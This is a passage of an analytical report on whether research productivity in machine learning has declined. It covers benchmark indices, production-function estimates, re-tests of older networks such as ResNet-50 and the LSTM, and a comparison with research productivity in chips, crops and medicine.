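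The index is a rough measure, partly because only 1,106 of the pairs have ten or more entries. The size of an improvement also depends on whether researchers report accuracy or error. In the 2015 ImageNet contest, the winning top-5 error fell by 46 percent, but top-5 accuracy rose by only 3 percent, so the same result would add 14 times as much to the index if reported as error. Missing results are probably a smaller problem. Ott and colleagues checked 365 papers and estimated that Papers With Code holds about a third of all record-setting results, but when a result is missing, the next record in the database usually includes its gain.

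### How new benchmarks can hide a slowdown

The index can grow steadily even if progress on every benchmark soon stops. Suppose researchers improve each benchmark by 16 percent in its first year, 8 percent in its second, 4 percent in its third and nothing after that. If they introduce the same number of benchmarks every year, the improvements always add up to 28 percent per new benchmark. The index then doubles every two and a half years, about as fast as the actual index, for as long as researchers keep introducing benchmarks at that rate.

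The index's growth can even speed up when researchers create fewer benchmarks. If the number of new benchmarks halves in this example, growth rises from 28 percent towards 40 percent, because the older ones still contribute their usual gains while the divisor is half as large. This may have affected the real index. Ott and colleagues, who used the same database, found that researchers created language benchmarks at an accelerating rate between 2015 and 2018 and that this slowed in 2020.

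Adding benchmarks is still useful because it lets the index count progress on new problems, which Besiroglu's fixed set of 93 leaves out. But steady growth in the index does not show that ideas for any given problem remained plentiful.

Douglas and Verstyuk say that others can continue the index. Doing so now requires another source of results, because Papers With Code shut down in July 2025, according to Coursera. Its old data remain available.

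### The production function

Douglas and Verstyuk explain progress with a standard economic formula:

output = productivity × computing^0.2 × labour^0.8

Computing is the total computing power of the machines that American businesses own. The calculation uses spending on computers, the price of computation and the rate at which old machines wear out or become obsolete. Labour is the number of computer systems analysts and computer scientists working in the United States.

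The 0.2 weight on computing, the capital share, comes from data on American research and development firms rather than data on AI. These firms spent about 80 percent of their value added on employees in 2017, and under textbook assumptions the remaining 20 percent is the weight of capital. Productivity can vary from year to year in the model, but Douglas and Verstyuk estimate only its average, so the model has no built-in decline.

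The formula offers an explanation for the slow growth of papers and patents. Computing power has a weight of 0.2 in the formula and doubles about every two years, which is enough to double output about every ten years.

For image classification, measured by top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, the model has an R-squared of 0.66, so it explains about two-thirds of the variation in the scores. This is the worst fit of the six measures and rests on 12 observations. Even a much better fit would be weak evidence on whether progress slowed, because almost any rising line fits a rising series fairly well. A straight line through the logarithms of the eight winning accuracies in the ImageNet contest has an R-squared of 0.90, although progress clearly slowed after 2015.

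### Constant productivity by another definition

Douglas and Verstyuk's productivity is not the research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measure. Douglas and Verstyuk divide the level of the technology, not its growth rate, by the input. The two measures can behave very differently, as in this example where the index and the combined input both double every two and a half years:

| Year | Combined input | Index | Index ÷ input | Growth per year | Growth per unit of input |
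|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 32% | 32 points |
| 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 32% | 16 points |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 32% | 8 points |
| 7.5 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 32% | 4 points |

Productivity stays at 1 throughout by Douglas and Verstyuk's definition, but halves every two and a half years by Bloom and colleagues' definition. The returns to research effort, r, are 1 in this case.

If the constant-productivity formula correctly describes the benchmark index, research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it halved every 2.5 to 3 years. That is a fall of 21 to 24 percent a year, near the top of Besiroglu's range.

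Dividing the level by the input makes sense for papers and patents, since each year's researchers produce that year's papers, but less sense for benchmark records, which carry over from one year to the next. Taken literally, the formula implies that if half the researchers left and half the computers broke down, the best programs would become half as good. Douglas and Verstyuk acknowledge the difficulty. When inputs shrink but the technology doesn't get worse, measured productivity in their model necessarily rises.

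### Inputs that grow too slowly

The inputs Douglas and Verstyuk measured grew too slowly to account for the index. Computing contributed about 7 percent a year, and growth in the number of computing workers had slowed substantially since 2000. Benchmark scores therefore tended to exceed the model's predictions in the last decade, as if researchers had become more productive even by Douglas and Verstyuk's definition.

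The more likely explanation is that the inputs are too broad. They cover all computers and everyone in a whole occupation, most of whom do no AI research. Douglas and Verstyuk accept this, but argue that it doesn't matter as long as AI's share of each input stays constant. But that share surely rose after 2012. If machine learning researchers had grown from 1 to 10 percent of an occupation whose size stayed constant, research effort would have risen tenfold while the measured labour input stayed the same.

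They themselves write that the computing power used for AI research probably grew much faster in recent years than their estimate implies. They cite the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of the graphics processors used for AI, which rose from 3 percent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022.

More realistic inputs change the result considerably. The table applies the formula, with constant productivity, to different assumed growth rates for computing and labour. The labour figure in the last two rows is the tenfold rise in computer vision authors, spread over ten years.

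| Computing doubles every | Labour | Predicted doubling time of output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | constant | 10 years |
| 6 months, as for milestone AI models | constant | 2.5 years |
| 2 years | tenfold in ten years | 2.7 years |
| 6 months | tenfold in ten years | 1.5 years |

Either change alone is enough to match the index's actual doubling time. Douglas and Verstyuk report that the faster growth in computing improves the fit for most of their measures, though not for papers. With both changes, the inputs grow faster than the index, and productivity falls even by Douglas and Verstyuk's definition. The last row may be too extreme, because most projects did not expand their computing as quickly as the milestone models did. But the apparent rise in productivity depends entirely on input measures that leave out most of the expansion of AI research after 2012.

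### Gains in individual vision experiments

Besiroglu and colleagues set out to measure whether deep learning research depends more on equipment than other research does, not whether ideas were getting harder to find. They collected 151 vision models published between 2012 and 2021, and used 96 results on ImageNet and 40 on COCO in their main analysis.

The study measured each model's gain, in log-odds, over the median score of the older models that researchers at the time used for comparison. It then estimated how the gain varied with the computing power used for training and with the team's human capital, the study's rating of the team's ability based on its publication record.

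| Benchmark | Elasticity for human capital | Elasticity for computing | Yearly trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.25–0.35 | 0.11–0.14 | 0.051 |
| COCO | 0.32–0.35 | 0.25 | 0.013 |
| Both together | 0.28–0.30 | 0.15–0.18 | 0.032 |

An elasticity is the percentage by which the gain rises when an input rises by 1 percent. With an elasticity of 0.3, doubling the input raises the experiment's gain by 23 percent (2^0.3 = 1.23), so the gain per unit of input falls by 38 percent. Ten times the input doubles the gain, so the gain per unit falls by 80 percent.

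In the pooled estimates, a team with twice the human capital and twice the computing power makes a gain only 34 to 39 percent larger.

Besiroglu and colleagues' estimates also suggest that Douglas and Verstyuk give computing too little weight. By those estimates, a well-run deep learning project should spend 29 to 44 percent of its budget on computing. Douglas and Verstyuk used 20 percent, a figure drawn from research firms in general.

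### What the upward trend means

The yearly trend appears to be evidence against a decline. With the same human capital and computing power, gains grew by about 3 percent a year on ImageNet and COCO together and 5 percent a year on ImageNet alone. At those rates, gains would be 33 and 58 percent larger after nine years. On COCO alone, the trend is too small to distinguish from zero.

These figures do not measure growth in research productivity. The equation already contains a separate adjustment for each year, which is meant to capture how much easier or harder progress had become by then. A trend that changed only from one year to the next would duplicate those adjustments, and no statistical method could tell the two apart. Unless Besiroglu and colleagues left some adjustments out, the trend must come from differences between models published earlier and later in the same year. The estimated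 trend also falls from 0.050 with six-month periods to 0.020 with eighteen-month periods, though chance could explain part of that difference.

When Besiroglu and colleagues use their results to predict economic growth, they assume that ideas get harder to find. They set the parameter that corresponds to β at 0.5, so each advance makes the next percentage gain harder.

### Old baselines and missing failures

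A small increase in the age of baselines could produce the trend. If vision models improve steadily, a paper that compares its model with one from three years ago will report a gain 50 percent larger than if it had used one from two years ago. To produce the pooled trend, the typical baseline would only have had to go from two years old in 2012 to two years and eight months old in 2021. To produce the ImageNet trend, it would have had to reach about three years and two months. This is quite plausible, because many papers kept using the original ResNet from 2015 as their baseline.

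Using a single baseline for a whole year would have a similar effect. A model published in December would be compared with the same baseline as one published in January, even though it came after eleven more months of progress.

Selection is a less complete explanation. The data include only the best model from each publication, and only if its computing power could be worked out. Failed experiments are also missing, partly because the equation uses the logarithm of the gain, which is undefined for a model that fell short of its baseline. These omissions make the average gain look too large, but they create an upward trend only if the filter became stricter over time, for example because reviewers demanded bigger improvements as more papers competed for attention.

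Besiroglu and colleagues expect any selection bias to be small and mainly to exaggerate the benefit of computing power. But they also warn that their computing figures are approximate and leave out trial runs, which probably makes the estimated elasticity too low. The trend may then include some of the benefit of growing computing power. The computing used by the largest ImageNet models doubled about every nine months. If the typical model kept pace, raising the pooled elasticity for computing from 0.18 to 0.21 would remove the pooled trend.

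### Gains per paper and progress in the field

Besiroglu and colleagues measured gains per paper, so output per researcher could have fallen steeply even if the upward trend is real. If ten teams using similar methods each beat the same baseline by 0.5 log-odds in the same year, each paper counts as a gain of 0.5, but the best score in the field rises by only about 0.5 in total. If only one team had worked on the problem a few years earlier and made the same gain, output per paper would be unchanged, but the field's gain per team would have fallen by 90 percent.

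The dissertation's data show roughly this, with ten times as many vision authors and no visible increase in the pace of progress. Both results can be right if more and more of the papers overlapped in content.

### What the measurements leave open

Differences in how studies define productivity and count inputs can explain why these studies seem to find no decline. Those differences do not settle how much credit researchers should get for opening up new problems. A fixed set of benchmarks gives no credit for this work, and the index may give too much, because it has no common scale for judging whether a new test is harder than the one it replaced.

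Uncertainty about the computing power devoted to AI research also remains, though it affects the size of the fall more than its direction.

More recent papers do not agree. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) reports that each major breakthrough from AlexNet to large language models increased the field's capacity for ideas, but that researchers then used up those ideas faster. This supports both a reset in 2012 and a decline afterward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that AI research probably gets harder, as other research does, but that it is unclear whether the slowdown has already begun or whether AI systems that help with research will first make it more productive.

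## How much of the reported progress survives re-testing?

Most of the accuracy gains in image classification were real, but many of the network designs credited with them added little. When researchers retested older and newer designs on equal terms, the newer ones lost about four-fifths of their published lead over a 2015 network, because most of that lead had come from better training. Among image-search methods and early language models, newer designs barely beat older ones or did worse. The transformer is the main exception, with a large advantage over earlier language models that seems to grow with scale.

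### Retraining a 2015 network

A network's accuracy depends on its design and its training recipe. The recipe covers how long the network trains, how the size of the training steps shrinks, and how the software distorts or blends pictures to keep the network from memorising them. Papers often introduced a new design together with a newer recipe, then compared the result with an old network's original score, so the comparison could not show which change helped.

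In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) kept the design of ResNet-50, the 50-layer version of ResNet, and changed only the training recipe. The network's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet was 75.3 percent with the original recipe and 76.1 percent with the one from the widely used PyTorch library. Their best recipe raised it to 80.4 percent.

Part of that 5.1-point gain came from extra computing power, since the best recipe uses 600 passes through the training images and the original used only 90. But a recipe with 100 passes over smaller images reached 78.1 percent with a little over half the original amount of arithmetic, so more than half of the gain needed no extra computing power.

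Wightman and colleagues also trained other networks with the 600-pass recipe. The table lists six that do about as much arithmetic per image as ResNet-50 and gives their lead over it in percentage points.

| Network | Lead in published scores | Lead with the same recipe |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-50 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| SE-ResNet-50 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| ResNet-50-D | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| RegNetY-4GF | 3.3 | 1.1 |
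| EfficientNet-B4 | 6.8 | 1.2 |
| ViT-S (a small vision transformer) | 3.7 | 0.2 |

The average lead shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.4. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the newer networks, because Wightman and colleagues tuned the recipe for ResNet-50. EfficientNet-B4, for example, scored 82.9 percent with its own recipe and 81.6 percent with theirs. Using each network's best score under any of these recipes gives an average lead of 0.65 points, a fifth of the published lead.

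A shared training recipe can favor one network over another. Wightman and colleagues tuned a separate recipe for the small vision transformer. ResNet-50 led by 0.3 points when both networks used its recipe, and the transformer led by 1.2 points when both used the transformer's. When each used its own recipe, the transformer led by 0.5 points on ImageNet's validation images and by 1.3 on the newer photographs that Benjamin Recht and colleagues had collected. The transformer may therefore have a real advantage, though a much smaller one than the published 3.7 points.

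Luck can account for some of the smaller published gains. Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with one recipe 100 times, changing only the random numbers used in training, and its accuracy ranged from 79.5 to 80.0 percent. A team that reports the best of many runs can gain a few tenths of a percentage point without improving its method.

### Where the missing gains came from

A second study, *Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021), broke the improvement into steps, starting with a 200-layer ResNet that scored 79.0 percent. Better training alone raised the score to 82.2 percent, and two small design changes from later papers raised it to 83.4. Changing the network's depth and the size of its input images then brought the best version to 84.4 percent. EfficientNet-B7, the largest in its family, scored 84.7.

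The old ResNet was therefore 5.7 points behind. The training methods closed 56 percent of that gap, the two design changes closed 21 percent, and the resizing closed about 18 percent. The same training methods also raised the score of a video-recognition ResNet from 73.4 to 77.4 percent, while the two design changes added 0.8 points.

One of Bello and colleagues' enlarged ResNets matched the accuracy of EfficientNet-B6. It used 1.8 times as much arithmetic per image, but each training step was 2.7 times as fast on Google's chips. EfficientNet's layers do little arithmetic but move a lot of data in and out of memory. Hernandez and Brown counted only arithmetic, so some of the record efficiency gain they credited to EfficientNet may have saved no time in practice.

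Some of the progress did come from new designs. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* began by retraining ResNet-50 with the methods used for vision transformers, which improved it a great deal. It then copied the transformer's design choices one by one, except for the attention mechanism, until the convolutional network outperformed a leading vision transformer. Many of the transformer's design ideas were therefore useful even without attention, the part that had attracted the most interest.

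### Old methods in other fields

The results are worse for metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together so that a search can find them. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) compared 14 methods, two from 2006 and twelve from 2016 to 2019. It used the same network and the same amount of automatic tuning for every method, and averaged ten training runs for each.

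Many papers had claimed to more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, one of the two older methods. In the re-test, a model trained with the contrastive loss returned a matching image first in 68.1 percent of searches on a set of bird photographs, more often than with any newer method. The best newer methods scored 85.5 percent on cars, compared with 81.8 percent for the contrastive loss, and 76.2 percent on retail products, compared with 73.1 percent. Those are relative improvements of 4 to 5 percent, although on cars the newer method made a fifth fewer mistakes.

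Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the inflated claims to a 2016 paper that ran the older methods badly. That paper used only a small fraction of the available image pairs and set one parameter about ten times too high. Later papers mostly copied its low scores instead of running the old methods again. Some also started from a better network than the methods they compared against. Before any metric learning, ResNet-50 found the right kind of bird in 48.7 percent of searches, compared with 41.1 percent for the older GoogLeNet.

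Results for image generators are less clear. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, pairs one network that generates images with another that learns to distinguish them from real ones. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven versions on four image collections, testing 100 combinations of settings for each. It found no evidence that any version consistently beat one from the original 2014 paper. A supposedly bad version could outperform a supposedly good one with enough tuning.

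That conclusion is stronger than Lucic and colleagues' scores justify. On celebrity faces, the 2014 version averaged 55.0 and the best newer version 30.0 on their measure of the difference between generated and real images, where lower is better. Another newer version, WGAN, had a better average than the 2014 version on all four image collections, and the gap was clear on faces and clothing. They also used a single network architecture and fairly simple images, and they acknowledge that harder images might reveal larger differences.

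*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) is the best early re-test for language models. It used the same automatic tuner to choose the settings for the LSTM, a design from 1997, and two newer designs. The table shows perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. A perplexity of 60 means roughly that predicting the next word is as uncertain as picking from 60 equally likely words, so lower is better. All the models have about 24 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

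| Model | Published perplexity | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.4 (2014) | 58.3 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 (2016) | 62.2 |
| Cell found by automated search | 64.0 (2016) | 59.7 |

The published scores show 14 points of progress in two years. After equal tuning, the oldest design, the LSTM, did best of the three. It also did best on a second collection of text. On a third, where models predict single characters, it roughly tied with the Recurrent Highway Network. Melis and colleagues concede that their set-up might favour LSTMs, but think it more likely that the inventors of the newer design had already tuned it more thoroughly.

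### Testing the gains in language models

The transformer appeared the same year as that re-test, and its advantage was far too large to explain by tuning. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, from published results, that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to find which inventions could account for this gain.

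The experiments replaced one component at a time in a small transformer of 3.6 million parameters with an alternative, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach a fixed level of prediction error.

| Change | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each block of layers instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW training method instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
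| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU, functions applied inside each layer | 1.17-fold |
| Different schedules for the size of training steps | under 1.05-fold |

These gains also overlapped. Undoing four post-2017 changes separately implied a combined gain of 3.55-fold, but undoing all four together reduced efficiency only 1.33-fold. The second figure is sensitive to the method used, since comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, between 23 and 78 percent of the separate gains remained when the changes were combined. Multiplying the gains from separate papers will therefore exaggerate the field's progress, even if each paper reports its own gain correctly.

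For larger changes, Gundlach and colleagues trained models of many sizes and fitted a curve to the results:

prediction error = 1.9 + A × (computing power)^(−α)

The 1.9 is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A is a constant for each design, and the exponent α measures how quickly the rest of the error falls as computing power grows. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's efficiency advantage nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's computing power. Gundlach and colleagues put the advantage at 7.9-fold in their smallest comparison and about 77-fold at the scale of 2017's leading models.

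Gundlach and colleagues gave the LSTM a fair chance in the comparison by basing it largely on Melis and colleagues' tuned version, then improving it by removing dropout. They caution that researchers have spent far more effort learning to scale transformers, so better settings for large LSTMs might exist.

At the scale of 2023 models, the current version of their paper accounts for a 3,360-fold gain, about half the 6,930-fold gain in its first version. The switch to an early transformer contributes a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and the amount of training text contributes 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the 3,360-fold gain is 81 percent of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues reported, so most of the reported progress holds up.

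That total is very uncertain because it applies curves from small experiments to models with roughly 100,000 times as much computing power. Changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter moves the total to anywhere between 485 and 35,860. At the scale of the experiments, the gain was about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would have brought in ten years.

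The choice of baseline can make an unchanged design appear to improve. Gundlach and colleagues consider a fixed transformer design that developers train with more computing power each year. Its efficiency advantage grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at twofold when measured against a simpler transformer. Some of the efficiency growth credited to researchers after 2017 may therefore have come only from training an existing design with more computing power.

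Other evidence suggests that the later changes mattered more than these experiments imply. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026. They attribute this to better algorithms, though faster chips also shorten training time. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so none of the gain can come from switching from LSTMs to transformers. Gundlach and colleagues could also have missed substantial progress, either from better selection of training text, which they did not test, or from changes after 2023, when their study stops.

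### Did later papers add little, or did researchers look in the wrong place?

Metric learning gives the strongest evidence that later papers added little. Twelve methods over four years brought small gains on two of three image collections and none on the third. The LSTM's two rivals also did not improve on it, and the small changes to transformers helped less together than separately. If these results are typical, output per researcher was well below what published scores suggest.

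Research productivity fell faster than published results suggest only if the share of published gains that were real shrank over time. If that share were a fifth in every year, productivity would be a fifth of its apparent level but would fall at the same rate. If the share dropped from 80 to 20 percent over eight years, an apparent decline of 20 percent a year would really be 33 percent.

Re-testing would probably reduce the reported progress somewhat. With its original training recipe, ResNet-50 beat AlexNet's contest entry by about 13 percentage points, far more than the 5 points that better training later added to ResNet-50. Most later designs had reported leads over ResNet-50 of less than 5 points, so better training could account for them. But none of these studies retrained AlexNet with a modern recipe, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

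The ResNet experiments mainly suggest that old designs still had large gains left in them. ResNet-50 gained 5 points of accuracy six years after its invention, and the LSTM's perplexity fell by a quarter. The ideas from the first years after AlexNet had evidently not been exhausted when accuracy gains slowed in 2016. Too many people may have been designing new networks instead of improving the training of existing ones. In the idea production function, such misdirected effort lowers output per researcher without making ideas scarcer, so attributing the decline to depletion would overestimate β.

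This explanation also has limits, because nobody could have used the 2021 recipes in 2015. Label smoothing, which stops a network from becoming overconfident in its labels, and stochastic depth, which skips random layers during training, were both published in 2016. RandAugment, a method for distorting training pictures, followed in 2019. The largest single gain in Bello and colleagues' study, 1.5 points, came from reducing weight decay, a penalty on large connection strengths. Researchers could already change that setting in 2015, but reducing it helped only in combination with the newer techniques.

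Researchers were finding good ideas about training after 2015, but papers on new designs often got the credit. This hardly affects estimates based on a whole field's best scores, because an accuracy of 80 percent counts the same whether a new layer or a new training method produced it. It matters much more for estimates that add up the gains of individual papers, like the upward trend that Besiroglu and colleagues found in vision experiments.

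The LSTM is better evidence of neglected gains. Its improvement relied on techniques from 2016, including a new form of dropout, but removing any one of them left its perplexity between 63 and 65, close to the best published score for a model of its size. Much of the remaining improvement came from careful tuning, which other teams could have done with enough computing power. The transformer shows that searching for new designs could also produce large gains, though it was the only one of the many designs in these studies to improve results that much.

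Re-tests are a biased sample that probably makes old methods look better than they were. Researchers re-run famous methods such as ResNet and the LSTM, which became famous because they worked unusually well. An average network from 2015 would probably gain less from modern training. Karl and colleagues add that re-tests are rare because a new method is much easier to publish than a careful run of an old one. Researchers who do re-test old methods are likely to choose cases where they already suspect a weak baseline. The four-fifths of the lead that vanished in image classification is therefore better read as an upper estimate for machine learning as a whole.

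## Does the decline resemble that of older fields?

The decline resembles those in older fields but was much faster. Chip makers, crop breeders and medical researchers also kept up their pace of progress by continually adding researchers. Research productivity usually took between 7 and 20 years to halve in those fields, compared with about three years in computer vision after 2012. Most of the difference comes from how quickly people joined computer vision, and some may come from comparing a young field with mature ones.

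### Chips, crops, medicine and the whole economy

Bloom and colleagues divided progress by research input in several fields, and computer chips are their clearest case. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Over that period, research spending by some 40 chip companies and equipment makers rose 18-fold, measured by the number of researchers it could have hired. Since the pace of progress stayed the same, a researcher in 2014 contributed one-eighteenth as much as a researcher in 1971.

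| Field | Output | Research input | Period | Yearly fall in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Growth in transistors per chip | Company research spending | 1971–2014 | 6.8% |
| Corn | Growth in yield per acre | Public and private research spending | 1969–2009 | 9.9% (seeds only), 6.2% (with crop protection) |
| Soybeans | Growth in yield per acre | Public and private research spending | 1969–2009 | 7.3% (seeds only), 4.4% (with crop protection) |
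| Wheat | Growth in yield per acre | Public and private research spending | 1969–2009 | 6.1% (seeds only), 3.3% (with crop protection) |
| Cotton | Growth in yield per acre | Public and private research spending | 1969–2009 | 3.4% (seeds only), a rise of 1.3% (with crop protection) |
| New drugs | Number approved in the US | Industry research spending | 1970–2015 | 3.5% |
| All cancers | Years of life saved | Publications | 1975–2006 | 0.6% (all papers), 5.1% (clinical trials) |
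| Breast cancer | Years of life saved | Publications | 1975–2006 | 6.8% (all papers), 10.1% (clinical trials) |
| Heart disease | Years of life saved | Publications | 1968–2011 | 3.7% (all papers), 7.2% (clinical trials) |
| Publicly traded firms | Growth in sales | Each firm's research spending | Three decades between 1980 and 2015 | 11.1% |
| US economy | Growth in total factor productivity | Spending on research and other intellectual property | 1930–2015 | 5.3% |

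Total factor productivity is the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and equipment. Bloom and colleagues estimated the years of life saved by multiplying the share of deaths a disease causes by the years of life a typical victim loses and by the percentage fall in the death rate. They counted papers and clinical trials as the research input because research spending is hard to divide among diseases.

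The figures for firms are the least convincing. Sales can grow for many reasons besides innovation, and Bloom and colleagues included only firms whose sales had grown over each decade. Even so, research productivity rose in only 12 percent of the firms they followed for three decades.

The choice of wage affects all the figures that start from spending. As more people went to college, the average graduate may have become less able. Graduate wages would then understate the cost of hiring an equally good researcher, and using them would overstate the growth in research input. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) repeated the calculations in *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* with economic output per person in place of graduate wages. The half-life of research productivity lengthened from 13 to 16 years for the US economy and from 10 to 12 years for chips, changes too small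 to matter here.

### Machine learning beside the older fields

The table below compares some of these cases with the machine learning estimates from earlier sections. The half-lives are easier to compare than the yearly rates, because the rates for the older fields are continuously compounded and so are slightly higher than the equivalent ordinary percentage falls.

| Field | Research input doubled every | Yearly fall in productivity | Productivity halved every |
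|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 16 years | 5% | 13 years |
| Computer chips | 10 years | 7% | 10 years |
| Heart disease (clinical trials) | 10 years | 7% | 10 years |
| Corn (seed research) | 9 years | 10% | 7 years |
| Publicly traded firms | 10 years | 11% | 6 years |
| 93 machine learning benchmarks | – | 4–26% | 2.3–17 years |
| Staff across the AI sector | 3.3 years | 19% | 3.3 years |
| Computer vision, all authors | 2.4–3.6 years | 17–25% | 2.4–3.6 years |
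| Computer vision, deep learning authors only | 13 months | 47% | 13 months |
| Staff at leading AI companies | 10 months | 58% | 10 months |

Research productivity fell faster in machine learning than in any of the older fields by every figure except the low end of Tamay Besiroglu's range for the 93 benchmarks. That end overlaps with the older fields but fits the raw data poorly. The calculations in the last four rows assume steady progress, so productivity necessarily falls as fast as input rises. For the older fields, Bloom and colleagues measured progress and input separately, except that they assumed a constant growth rate for chips.

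Some of the steepest estimated declines in machine learning closely resemble one in the chip data. In 1971 Intel was a young company with 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending. When Bloom and colleagues counted only Intel's research, input rose 347-fold and productivity halved every five years instead of every ten. The chips were the same, so the steeper fall came entirely from counting one small company whose research grew much faster than the industry's. Counts of deep learning authors that start in 2012 and counts of staff at the leading AI companies have the same problem.

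Counting research aimed at other goals can exaggerate the decline in research productivity for chips, as it can for machine learning. Semiconductors accounted for 75 percent of Intel's patents in 1970 but 8 percent in 2010. Bloom and colleagues weighted each company's spending by the semiconductor share of its patents, which reduced the rise in research input from 18-fold to 8-fold and lengthened the half-life of research productivity to about 14 years. Clancy calculates that the decline would disappear only if the share of chip research aimed at fitting in more transistors had dropped from 100 percent to about 5 percent.

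### How much of the difference comes from faster entry?

Research productivity fell faster in computer vision than in chips, and faster growth in research input accounts arithmetically for almost all of the difference. Progress was roughly steady in both fields, so productivity fell about as fast as input rose. The chip industry took 43 years to expand its research 18-fold, while the number of vision authors rose tenfold in about a decade.

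The arithmetic does not show whether vision researchers used up ideas faster for the progress they made, but one way to check is to compare how many more researchers each field needs to keep up the same percentage growth after its technology doubles. Bloom and colleagues estimate that β, which measures how much past progress slows further progress, is 0.2 for chips, so each doubling requires about 15 percent more researchers. Assuming efficiency doubled every nine months, the figure for vision is about 19 percent counting all vision authors and 61 percent counting only deep learning authors. For the US economy, where β is 3.4, each doubling of productivity requires more than ten times as many researchers.

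By this measure, computer vision is quite similar to chips and very different from the economy as a whole. Research productivity fell quickly in both computer vision and chips, mainly because so many people joined those fields. Bloom and colleagues point out that research productivity fell faster for chips than for the wider economy, even though β for chips is the lowest they estimated.

However, β depends heavily on how one measures the technology. Clancy notes that a corn plant in Iowa yielded about as much in 2020 as in 1963, and that harvests per acre more than doubled because farmers grew more than twice as many plants per acre. Judged by yield per plant, decades of corn research would seem to have achieved almost nothing. Similarly, using the square root of the transistor count would halve the measured rate of improvement in chips and double β, but research productivity would still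 halve every ten years. Half-lives are therefore safer to compare across fields than β or the returns to research effort, r.

The age of the fields may also matter. Integrated circuits were more than ten years old in 1971, when Bloom and colleagues' chip series begins, and American farmers had been planting hybrid corn since the 1930s. Their figures describe fields that already had large research staffs, while the machine learning figures begin with a breakthrough and a small group of specialists. A fairer comparison would use the first decade of chip research, which their series doesn't cover.

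Computer vision could not have kept adding researchers at its rate for as long as the chip industry did at its own. Tenfold growth every decade for 43 years would multiply the number of researchers by about 20,000. When recruitment slows, the fall in productivity should eventually slow, but progress should slow too. A half-life of three years is therefore best read as describing the boom years.

Results from China offer some support for the idea that rapid expansion makes research productivity fall faster. Clancy cites a 2020 study by Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund that repeated the analysis of firms for Germany and China. Productivity fell about as fast in Germany as in the United States but much faster in China, where companies had been expanding their research from a lower base.

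### Times when productivity rose

In some older fields, research productivity rose for years before it fell, and cancer is the best example. In Bloom and colleagues' data, the years of life saved per clinical trial rose substantially from 1975 to the mid-1980s. The figure then fell from more than eight years per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over one in 2006, halving about every seven years. For breast cancer, it fell from around 16 to less than one, halving at least every five years.

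These falls are steeper than the averages for 1975–2006, which include the earlier rise. A decline looks faster when it is measured from a high point, as it is in studies of machine learning that begin in 2012. Even so, productivity fell more slowly in breast cancer research after its peak than in computer vision.

The cancer figures may also overstate the rise because they rely on the share of patients who survive five years after diagnosis. That share goes up when doctors find tumours earlier, even if the patients die at the same age. More screening could therefore have produced part of the apparent rise.

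Research productivity for new drugs fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, then roughly doubled by 2014, reaching a fifth of its 1970 level. Yearly approvals vary a lot, however, and 2014 was one of the best years on record.

Cotton is the only crop for which research productivity rose over the whole period by either measure. With crop protection included, research input increased only 1.7-fold in 40 years, while the growth rate of yields almost tripled. Clancy also finds long periods when research on cotton and wheat barely grew and yields kept improving at the same rate. Bloom and colleagues wrote in the 2020 version of their paper that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look", which is a little too strong given their own cotton figures.

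None of these cases closely matches AlexNet, because the data do not show that the improvement came from one new method that most of the field then adopted. The neural network that Stockfish's developers added in 2020 is a closer parallel, though on a much smaller scale.

Better parallels may be lacking partly because economists can measure only some fields. Erdil and colleagues quote Bloom and colleagues, who wanted to include the falling price of light but could not work out which research to count, because electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed. Fields like lighting, in which one method replaced another, are the hardest to fit into the calculation. The remaining cases probably make research look more like the slow depletion of one set of ideas than it really is.

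### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

Economists dispute what the older figures mean, and some of the objections also apply to machine learning.

Erdil and colleagues found that data for the US economy contain too little information to establish that the number of researchers affects growth at all. The 13-year half-life alone therefore cannot show that ideas became scarce.

Alexey Guzey and co-authors argued in 2021 that nobody should use total factor productivity to measure innovation. Economists infer it from other statistics, and their estimates can vary enormously. Erdil and colleagues cite two estimates of its growth in China between 1978 and 2004, one of 3.6 percent a year and one close to zero. This objection is a good reason to give less weight to the figure for the US economy, but it has little bearing on transistor counts, crop yields or death rates, and research productivity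 fell in most of those cases too. A review published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports that better measures of agricultural technology than yields also indicate a slowdown, which neither the climate nor pests can easily explain.

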